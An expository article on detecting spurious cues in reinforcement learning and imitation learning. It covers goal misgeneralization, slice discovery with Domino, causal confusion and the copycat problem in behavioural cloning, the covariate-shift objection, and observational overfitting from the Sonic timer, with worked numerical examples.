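# Detecting spurious cues in reinforcement learning trajectories

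## Agents, trajectories and spurious cues: the background

In machine learning, a spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer during training but does not make that answer right. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, and so often err on patients without a drain. Researchers have built many tools for finding such cues in labelled images and texts.

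Reinforcement learning agents also pick up spurious cues, but their data consist of long sequences of observations and actions. Each step depends on the ones before it, and the whole sequence may have only a single score at the end. Most tools designed for labelled data can't be applied to these sequences without changes.

### How an agent learns to act

An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment. For example, it might control a robot that must bring a parcel to a door. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns what it has observed into an action, such as a turn or a step forward. The environment changes in response and returns the next observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. One run from start to end is an episode, also called a rollout when someone samples it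 for training or testing. The recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a factor of 0.99 makes a final reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

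A level is one instance of the environment, such as a generated maze or a coding task. Designers often generate a fresh level for each episode so that the agent cannot memorise a route. Murphy distinguishes an agent's need to cope with unfamiliar situations inside a level from its need to cope with unfamiliar levels. A robot can do the first well and still fail at the second.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) contrasts two common ways to train a policy by the feedback they use. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives rewards, and the algorithm makes actions that led to high return more likely. Imitation learning instead uses an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised training in which the network learns to predict the expert's action from an observation.

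Neither rewards nor demonstrations include the reason an action is correct. Suppose a robot has to reach a door that happens to be under a lamp. If the robot heads for the lamp, it still receives the reward. Similarly, if a human demonstrator steers towards the door, a network that steers towards the lamp matches the demonstrator's actions at every step.

The agent's actions also affect the data it learns from. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) is an early statement of this problem in imitation learning, where the learner's predictions affect its later inputs, which breaks the usual assumption that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, the policy can create correlations that the environment does not contain, because an agent that always takes the same route sees the same things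 just before each reward. Suau (2025) discusses this as policy confounding in *Breaking Habits*.

### What makes a cue spurious

Defining a spurious cue requires an intervention, which means setting one feature to a chosen value, holding the rest fixed, and seeing what changes. Correlation alone is not enough, because the door also correlates with reward. Moving the lamp while leaving the door in place could change the robot's behaviour, which behaviour would earn the reward, or both. If the robot follows the lamp while the rewarded route stays the same, the lamp is a spurious cue.

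Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained a language-model agent by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each training run, they attached a meaningless tag to all the questions of one kind. Their definition requires that the tag make the agent much more likely to call a certain tool on the same question, and that calling that tool give no advantage on that question. To check the first condition, they posed each test question with and without the tag and took the difference between the two rates of tool use.

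The agent searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school mathematics problems when a tag imitating a web-index label was present, against 0.9% when it was absent. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. An evaluator who checked only final answers would have missed nearly all of this change in behavior, because the agent could search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A different cue, an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, raised searches by only 9.5 percentage points, yet accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. The size of a drop in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how strongly an agent depends on a cue.

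A feature's correlation with reward in the training data is only a reason to suspect that an agent uses it as a cue. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) overstates the case when it says that standard agents exploit any such feature. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like tags to the mathematics problems instead, with exactly the same imbalance, the tags barely affected how often the agent ran Python on factual questions. They think this is because the agent made little progress on the mathematics during training, while it got much better at the factual questions, and so had no well-learned habit for a tag to trigger. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on a contrast between two tasks. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-like tags attached to the well-learned factual questions raised searching by at most 3.5 points.

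Physical robots show the same problem. In a task from *CUPID* (2025), a robot must pull a book off a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book is stacked on top. In the demonstrations, a white background coincided with the horizontal pull. The trained policy succeeded in only 44% of test runs, because on a white background it often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, causing that book to fall.

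A useful landmark passes the test that the lamp fails. If the robot finds the door by its frame, moving the frame also moves the door, so the correct route changes along with the robot's behaviour. But a landmark can be reliable without causing anything. If every building the robot will ever enter had a lamp bolted above the door, steering by lamps would be sensible. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on which changes could really happen, and someone has to decide which those are before testing.

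Noise, such as the pattern of scuffs on the floor, varies from level to level and doesn't predict where the door is, so training doesn't consistently reward the policy for using it. In a small sample, though, scuffs can correlate with success by chance, and we need more levels to distinguish them from a cue.

Some spurious cues arise in ways specific to agents. An imitator can mistake a correlate of the expert's action for its cause (causal confusion), and an agent can learn to rely on scenery that differs between levels but does not affect how the environment works (observational overfitting).

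### Goal misgeneralization

When a spurious cue moves, an agent that has learned it may stop acting competently, or it may still act capably but appear to pursue a different objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term goal misgeneralization for the second case, when the agent earns little reward in a new environment as a result. Under the paper's formal definition, a policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and its trajectories are more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary, unoptimised policies.

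Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise the failure is one of ability. They show both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated well but followed the partner throughout, even though its observations included the mounting penalties.

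Spurious cues and goal misgeneralization overlap, but they are not the same. The agent that ran the pointless web searches above was responding to a spurious cue, though it was still answering the question. A robot that freezes when the lamp is in an unusual place also depends on the lamp, but it isn't pursuing any goal. Of these examples, only the robot that carries its parcel neatly to the lamp shows both.

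It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over a hundred maze agents and found that shape usually outweighed colour. Their agents' choices were still consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to some pairs of objects, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

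*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can fail to remove the wrong goal by dividing levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal (reach the lamp) is also best for the true goal (reach the door), so training there never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the true goal. If returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average. If training stops within α of the optimal return, the resulting policy may therefore still pursue the wrong goal.

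The α needed to reduce misgeneralization varies considerably between games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested standard training in three maze games. In two of them, agents kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, where a mouse must find cheese that usually lies on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues found that agents generalized much better in CoinRun once 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

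### Slice discovery on labelled data

A slice is a set of examples that share some characteristic, and slice discovery is the automatic search for coherent slices on which a model does unusually badly. The idea is that if the failures caused by a cue are concentrated in one recognisable slice, the search could expose the cue.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set the problem up as follows. Each example has an input X, a correct label Y and a hidden marker S, equal to 1 if the example belongs to the slice. All examples are independent draws from one distribution. A model h underperforms on the slice if

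E[m(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[m(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε,

where m is a score for a single prediction, such as whether it was correct, and ε is the smallest gap worth caring about. A slice discovery method receives the model and a labelled dataset, but not S. It must return rules that sort examples into groups, and it succeeds if, for every true slice, one of the rules picks out members of that slice with high enough precision. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, explain why the dataset should be one held back from training: deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so their mistakes there carry little information.

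Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, has three steps. It first embeds the inputs, turning each one into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. Its embedding networks are trained on inputs paired with text, such as images with captions, and place both in the same space.

The second step fits a mixture model, a statistical description of the data as a blend of clusters. Within a cluster the embeddings follow a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and the correct labels and the model's predictions each have their own frequencies. The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that make the data most probable, by maximising

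Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

Here i runs over examples and j over clusters; z is the embedding, y the correct label and ŷ the prediction. When γ is zero, this is ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ groups together examples that share a type of error, for instance all the false alarms, even if they look somewhat less alike.

The third step describes each cluster in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, which leaves whatever sets the cluster apart from that class. It then searches a large prepared list for the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For example, if a bird detector was trained on photographs in which birds mostly appear against the sky, its false alarms might form a cluster of empty skies. After Domino subtracts the average embedding of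 birdless pictures, "sky" should be among the best-matching phrases.

In the tests reported in its own paper, Domino found 36% of 1,235 known slices. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to how methods of this kind describe clusters in words. A separate language-based model writes the description, so the description can fit the pictures in a cluster and still miss what the faulty model was responding to.

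### The parcel robot

In an invented example with trajectory data, the parcel robot runs ten 100-step episodes in each of 500 generated levels. A lamp stands over the door in 475 of the levels and somewhere else in the other 25.

| Position of the lamp | Levels | Episodes | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the door | 475 | 4,750 | 4,655 | 95 | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 25 | 250 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
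| All levels | 500 | 5,000 | 4,705 | 295 | 94.1% |

The overall success rate is high, at 94.1%, but levels with a displaced lamp account for 200 of the 295 failures and only 5% of the episodes. Sorting the episodes by lamp position would reveal this pattern, but the log contains camera images and motor commands, with no column for lamp position. Even the sorted table would not show whether the displaced lamp causes the failures, since those 25 levels might also have longer corridors. Testing this requires moving the lamp within a level and running the robot again.

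Domino looks like the obvious tool for finding the group, but it takes three things for granted that the robot's log does not provide. It needs a correct label for every input. The log holds 500,000 steps and no note of the right action at any of them, only whether each episode succeeded. (Under behavioural cloning the expert's action can serve as a label, though only in the situations that the expert got into.)

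It also treats examples as independent. Ten episodes in one level share walls, door and lamp, and successive camera images are nearly identical, so 250 episodes with a displaced lamp are much weaker evidence than 250 unrelated X-rays.

It also assumes that an error belongs to one input, as it does when an X-ray is misread. But the robot might turn towards the lamp at step 12, spend the next 88 steps in a dead end and fail when time runs out. By then, the camera shows only a blank wall, not the lamp.

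## Cues created by earlier actions: causal confusion in imitation learning

Some spurious cues exist only because of earlier actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose two networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning from the same recordings. One sees everything the driver sees, and the other sees the same view with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions accurately. On the road, the network that can't see the dashboard drives well, but the other drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after braking begins, a policy that brakes only when the light is on never starts to brake.

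Masking one light would not remove the problem, because braking also slows the car and changes the gap to the vehicle in front. The next camera image therefore contains traces of the last action in many places. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a fraction of a second ago, so any trace of the last action predicts the next one. This problem doesn't arise in X-ray collections, because a doctor's diagnosis of one patient doesn't alter the next patient's scan.

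### Why held-out data cannot expose the mistake

De Haan and colleagues draw the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows run from Z, the previous state and action, to every feature X₁, …, Xₙ of the present observation. Some of these features, such as a pedestrian in the road, also have an arrow to the expert's present action A. The rest, such as the brake light, do not, but they still correlate with A because Z influences both them and the features the expert responds to. Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy fails because it treats a feature with no arrow to A as if it had one.

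Cloned policies are usually evaluated by their prediction error on held-out demonstrations. But the expert produced those demonstrations too, so the light coincides with braking in them just as it does in the training set. On them, a policy that follows the light makes mistakes only around the moments when the driver presses or releases the pedal. Once the policy drives the car, its own actions replace the expert's in Z, and the light no longer carries information about what an expert would do.

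Statistical analysis of the demonstrations doesn't solve this either. De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added the previous action to the observation and measured how much information each feature carried about the expert's next action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action carried 0.654 bits. Ranking features by their association with the expert's next action would therefore place the spurious cue above one of the real causes.

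Standard methods of causal discovery also test whether a feature still carries information once Z is known. Here all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the features mattered. They were this low because the car's position and speed follow almost exactly from its previous state and action, so they add almost nothing to Z even though the expert relies on them. De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires intervention. In the car, someone could switch the light on by hand and watch whether the driver brakes.

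### Adding the previous action on purpose

To test whether such cues cause harm, de Haan and colleagues added one to five standard tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the imitator also saw the previous action, either as an extra number in the observation or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In the comparison version, the extra number was random noise, or the screen had no added symbol. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations.

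All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies without the cue approached the expert's return as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the cue had lower held-out error than the one without it, but scored worse when it played.

Outside tests with planted cues, the evidence is more circumstantial. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a history of the car's positions.

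| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. That seems too strong. The pattern fits causal confusion, but the collision counts vary a lot, and nobody changed the history during a drive to see whether the network was relying on it.

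### Searching over masks

De Haan and colleagues also propose a way to find out which features are the real causes. With n features, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. They write a candidate as a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros in which a one means that the policy may use the feature. Training a separate policy for each mask would be hopeless for all but the smallest n, so they train a single network on all of them:

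π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, which sets the hidden features to zero. The network also receives the mask G as input, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. Each training step draws a random mask and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the features left visible. After training, each choice of mask gives a policy.

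The algorithm then draws a mask, runs the matching policy in the environment for an episode and records the return. It fits a linear score to all the returns so far, with one weight wᵢ for each feature. It draws the next mask with probability proportional to exp(w · G), so features with high weights appear more often. At the end it keeps the most probable mask. Because each feature has its own weight, the algorithm doesn't have to try all 2ⁿ masks, and it needs only the total return of each episode.

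Here is an invented example with two features, the pedestrian and the brake light. Suppose the policy's return is 10 with neither feature, 90 with the pedestrian alone, 5 with the light alone and 30 with both. If the search tries all four masks equally often, each feature's weight is the average return with the feature minus the average without it. The pedestrian's weight is 60 − 7.5 = 52.5 and the light's is 17.5 − 50 = −32.5, so the search keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

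The linear score can also mislead, because it has no term for a feature that helps when another is absent but hurts when it is present. If the light alone had earned 80 instead of 5, its weight would be 55 − 50 = 5, and the same calculation would keep both features, even though using both earns only 30.

If an expert is available, the search can use the expert's answers instead of returns. The algorithm still must run a mixture of the masked policies to collect states. It picks the states where the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores masks by how well their policies match the expert's answers.

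After tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper, the search identified the true causes and came close to the return of policies trained without the cue. Expert queries also identified the right features in both tasks, but they did not help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to agreement with an expert being an imperfect proxy for reward.

Images were harder to handle because a single pixel is not a meaningful feature. De Haan and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the picture. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Even 30 numbers allow about a billion masks. Running episodes improved the policy in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it brought the policy up to the level of an unconfounded one that also used the compressed images. To check the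 result in Pong, they replaced the supposedly irrelevant numbers with random values and rebuilt the images. The symbol showing the previous action changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles did not move.

This approach depends on disentangled features, where each number captures one factor of the scene. If a number mixes the pedestrian with the light, no mask can keep one and hide the other. De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed random rotation to the three numbers of the MountainCar observation, which preserves the information but mixes the features. After 30 episodes of search, the return was −137 with separate features and −145 with mixed ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −140 with separate features and −165 with mixed ones.

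Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) later tested the method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, using simulated robots that observed only their joint positions. It couldn't run on two of the robots because their observations had too many dimensions. On the other four, with 100 interactions with the environment, it scored lower than plain cloning from the same histories, for instance 145 against 293 in Hopper. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which they think failed to separate the features. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes learning causally disentangled features as almost impossible without built-in biases, and disputes that such features are needed. Its analysis still assumes that each dimension of an observation always refers to the same component of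 the scene, which isn't true of raw pixels.

Both versions of the search also run untested policies, so they need an environment where failure is acceptable, and the second also needs an expert's time. The demonstrator's gaze is easier to obtain and can hint at which parts of the input are relevant. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses gaze this way in Atari games that display the previous action.

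### The copycat problem

Wen and colleagues argue that many reported cases of causal confusion are caused by one cue, the expert's previous action. They call this the copycat problem. Suppose an expert driver waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. The expert's actions are a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "throttle", so a policy that repeats the expert's previous action is right at every step except the one where the light changes. When the same policy drives, it repeats its own previous action, so after stopping at the light it never starts again.

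They expect the problem where two conditions hold: the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time, and the policy can recover the last one from its observations. Two successive camera frames are often enough for the second. (Some papers use the word more loosely. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) applies it to any unintended shortcut behind apparently good performance.)

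To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, without observations. They did this separately for the expert's trajectories and the imitator's. If the imitator copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six robot tasks. In Hopper the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator, and in Humanoid it was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. The imitator also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's return in the tasks where its actions were most predictable relative to the expert's.

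This test needs only recorded actions, which makes it attractive to someone who already has many logs. But on its own, it can't establish whether predictable actions caused a failure or resulted from it. Some of the imitators never started to move, and a robot that is stuck for any reason produces very predictable actions.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wen and colleagues discouraged the copying. They trained the policy's internal features against a second network, which was trained to recover the previous action from them. This network also received the current action, so the policy lost only the information about the previous action that did not help predict the current one. Combined with a general penalty on the amount of information the features passed on, this training raised the return in Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The actions also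 became harder to predict in all six tasks. But the penalty alone raised the return in five of the six, so some of the gain may be unrelated to copying.

The same experiments show that an agent can depend on a spurious cue and still benefit from the input that carries it. Wen and colleagues' imitators copied earlier actions, yet adding the previous frame improved their return in five of the six tasks, because a robot that sees only its joint positions needs two frames to work out its speed. This weakens a popular rule of thumb, since causal confusion can occur without the symptom that de Haan and colleagues treat as a giveaway, which is worse performance with more information.

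A policy's actions can also be less predictable from its past actions than the expert's are. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) predicts each action from the previous one alone, then divides the expert's prediction error by the policy's. A ratio above 1 suggests copying. On three simulated tasks, policies trained by ordinary regression scored above 1. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, scored roughly 10 to 100 times below the expert's level of 1. Torne and colleagues interpret this as underuse of the past, though noisy actions would also lower the ratio. Training the policies to output their past actions as well brought the ratio close to 1 and improved their success.

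### Swapping one input at a time

A more direct test is to change the suspected cue and see whether the output changes. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) applied this test to a simulated drone that had to fly through forests after cloning about 5.5 million frames of an expert's flights. The drone's velocity commands had a median error of only 0.02 metres per second on held-out frames, but it then failed all 60 of its missions.

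Lee took held-out expert frames and replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Swapping in another frame's previous command changed the drone's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second and brought it to within 0.31 of the expert's command for that other frame. For comparison, the expert's commands for two frames typically differed by 1.13. Swapping the camera image or the goal changed the output by only 0.01, so the drone was in effect ignoring both.

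Lee writes that no offline metric reveals the shortcut. That is true of prediction error, but the swaps used only recorded frames and the trained policy, so this diagnosis does not require a simulator. However, a swapped frame may combine a speed and a last command that never occur together, and a network's response to impossible inputs can be hard to interpret. An experimenter who can choose an episode's starting state can avoid some of these combinations.

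When Lee withheld the last command and retrained the drone's policy, it copied the measured velocity instead, and the swap test gave a change of 1.17 metres per second for that input. Lee withheld both inputs from a later policy, which was also trained on additional data. The image and the goal then began to matter, with swap-test changes of 0.43 and 0.42, but the median error on expert frames rose to 0.31. Many inputs carry traces of the last action, so a policy may still rely on another cue after one has been found and removed.

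### The covariate shift objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that imitators rely too heavily on previous actions, but they reject causal confusion as the explanation. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in training and those it receives in use. Feedback makes this shift worse. If a car brakes by mistake, its next inputs include "braking", so it brakes again and drifts into situations the expert never demonstrated.

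Spencer and colleagues point out that a confounder, in the strict sense, makes the observed relation between state and action differ from the one an experiment would find. They find no true confounder in de Haan and colleagues' tests, because the imitator can observe all the variables. With unlimited demonstrations covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert, behavioural cloning would recover the expert's policy. They attribute the failures to too little data or an unsuitable model.

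If an imitator has error rate ε on the expert's states and an episode lasts T steps, cloning can add up to T²ε to the expert's cost, because one early mistake can raise the cost of every later step. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost, and the imitator visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the bound improves to TCuε where that is smaller.

With T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 5, that is 0.5 extra mistakes per episode instead of 10. The DAgger algorithm, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reduces this to 0.1. DAgger runs the imitator, asks the expert for the right action in the states the imitator reached, and retrains the imitator on the answers.

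Spencer and colleagues also reran some of the tasks, with 25 expert trajectories each. In MountainCar, cloning earned −105.4 with the previous action among the inputs and −107.8 without it, compared with −99.6 for the expert. The penalty that de Haan and colleagues had found did not appear, and Spencer and colleagues attributed this to stronger optimization and different networks. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, however, the return was lower with the previous action (4,451) than without it (5,349), though it varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance.

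The objection holds only if demonstrations cover every situation, and ordinary driving does not. The brake light is almost never on when the road is clear and the driver is about to accelerate, except at the moment the driver releases the brake. When a cue and a cause almost always occur together, a hundred times more data of the same kind won't help much.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

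De Haan and colleagues themselves describe causal confusion as an effect of distributional shift, and both sides agree that the policy relies on something it shouldn't. The remaining disagreement is over whether more demonstrations and a better model would be enough, or whether someone has to intervene.

Retraining on the imitator's own episodes cannot show whether its failures come from causal confusion or from training on the wrong distribution of states. De Haan and colleagues found that generative adversarial imitation learning, which compares the imitator's own runs with the expert's, did about equally well with and without the planted cue. Spencer and colleagues could credit this result to training on the right distribution of states. But those runs also break the link between the cue and the expert's action, so a causal explanation fits just as well.

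Adding demonstrations and changing nothing else is more informative. If the damage from a cue fades, the cause was probably too little data. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 policies with histories of different lengths. On two tasks that can be solved with a short history, longer histories hurt performance when demonstrations were scarce. The damage shrank as the data grew, and on one task it was no longer statistically significant at the largest dataset size. One common network design largely failed where another worked adequately. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting followed by covariate shift, and note that nobody has rigorously established causal confusion for diffusion policies. These results favour Spencer and colleagues, at least for this type of policy.

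Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning would fail, even with infinite data, if the expert's actions had a cause that the imitator can't observe. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a human driver who sees the tail light of the car in front, while the imitator doesn't.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, show how hidden information leads to copying. In their simplest task, one of five levers is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The imitator has to work it out from the sometimes incorrect feedback it gets after each pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 40% of the time.

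The imitator begins with a random pull, say of lever 1, and gets negative feedback. That feedback should multiply the odds of lever 1 against any other lever by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. But a cloned policy has learned from histories in which the expert made every pull, and an expert is 0.9/0.025 = 36 times likelier to pull lever 1 if it is correct. The policy treats its own guess as the expert's choice, so it multiplies the odds by 36 × 2/3 = 24 and becomes more confident in a lever each time pulling it fails.

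Swamy and colleagues computed these policies from the expert's exact probabilities, so the results were not due to a shortage of data. In the settings where cloning failed, the policy kept pulling its first lever and was right in one episode out of five, even after 2,000 steps. Small changes in the two error rates could make cloning fail where it had succeeded. A learner that used only the feedback as evidence, and not its own pulls, matched the expert wherever the feedback gave any information.

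Language-model agents seem to make a similar mistake. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that these agents imitate their own earlier responses as if they were examples to follow, and that in the same state, they imitate more strongly when the context is longer. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) measures how similar a model's final answer is to its preceding response, and finds that the similarity has the same distribution whether the earlier conversation was good or bad. If the models kept their earlier reasoning because it was sound, the similarity should drop after a bad conversation. Neither result comes from cloning an expert's trajectories, so they support the analogy more than they support either side of the dispute.

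Lee's drone is harder to classify. Its training set was large, but its expert had information about the forest that a camera with a 73-degree view could not supply. DAgger raised its success rate from zero to 21.1% of 180 missions, which is consistent with covariate shift being part of the problem. On the expert's frames, the retrained policy still followed the previous command and ignored the image, but on frames from its own flights, the image sometimes changed its command considerably. Further rounds of DAgger did no better. A swap test on expert frames alone would not have shown that the drone had begun to use its camera.

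## Cues that track progress: observational overfitting

Even with no expert to copy, an agent trained on reward can still learn to rely on a cue that its own behaviour creates. Suppose the parcel robot has a clock in view and has practised in one building until it takes the same route every time. It always reaches the second corner at 20 seconds, so "turn left at 20 seconds" earns as much reward as "turn left at the corner". In another building, or after a delay, the clock rule steers the robot into a wall.

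The name for this kind of failure comes from *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). The paper's best-known example is from the video game Sonic the Hedgehog.

### The timer in Sonic

Song and colleagues used the Sonic benchmark from *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), which has 47 training levels and 11 test levels. Sonic runs through levels full of obstacles, mostly to the right, and the reward is proportional to how far right he gets. Reaching the end of a level earns 9,000, plus up to 1,000 for speed. Song and colleagues trained policies on the training levels until the return reached 5,000.

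They then drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a policy's output. The maps highlighted background objects, such as clouds, and the scoreboard, which includes a timer. None of these affect what the character should do next, but they all change as it advances. The timer counts up, and the clouds slide backwards.

Song and colleagues also retrained the agent with only the scoreboard visible, and it still reached a return of 5,000. When they retrained it with the scoreboard covered by a black rectangle, the mean return on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so both gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

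A gain of about 10% means that the timer explains only a small part of the agent's difficulty on new levels. The exact share is hard to determine because the test episodes began at various points along each level, where less reward may remain than at the start. Sonic is also poorly suited to measuring this. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen collection of games, notes that agents struggled to generalize from Sonic's few training levels and that progress was hard to measure.

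### Training with only the cue, and without it

The scoreboard-only run shows that the scoreboard contains enough information to earn the training return. It doesn't show that the original agent used the scoreboard, because that agent could also see the platforms and enemies. It also doesn't show that the cue is spurious, since an agent that saw only the useful features might do just as well.

This check also needs a comparison with an agent that can't see the screen. Nichol and colleagues tested JERK, a simple algorithm that ignores the screen and replays the button sequences that have earned the most reward. The benchmark randomly delays a quarter of the actions by a sixtieth of a second to discourage such scripts. Even so, JERK scored 1,904 after practising on each test level, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 1,489 with the same amount of practice. An agent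 can therefore earn a fair amount of reward in Sonic without using the screen, and comparison with a blank-screen run would show how much the scoreboard adds.

An agent that fails to learn a task from a cue alone may still use that cue alongside other features. In an artificial control task, Song and colleagues showed networks only irrelevant, level-specific images. One network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, another could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of the second could not memorise even 2.

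Training without the cue is more informative because it measures harm. If hiding the timer during training raises the return on unseen levels, then training with the timer visible made the policy worse there. However, this compares two separately trained agents. Testing whether a particular policy uses the timer requires changing the timer while that policy plays.

If hiding the cue lowers the return, the hidden area may have contained something useful, such as Sonic's scoreboard, which counts the rings that protect the character. The agent may also need more time to learn. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard agent trained on partly masked Atari screens scored almost nothing in its first million steps and usually began to improve only after three million, so it is safer to compare agents at the same training return than after the same number of steps.

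*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment with planted cues in which the task was to balance a pole on a cart. One policy received four useful features and eight others that correlated with the best action in training but were noise in testing. It generalized worse than a policy that received only the four useful features. The survey calls restricting the input this way "remarkably effective", but the experiment's designers already knew which eight features to remove.

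### A model of irrelevant features

Sonic's levels differ in layout as well as in scenery, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scenery. Song and colleagues therefore built a model in which every level has the same states, actions, rewards and dynamics, and only the observation changes:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

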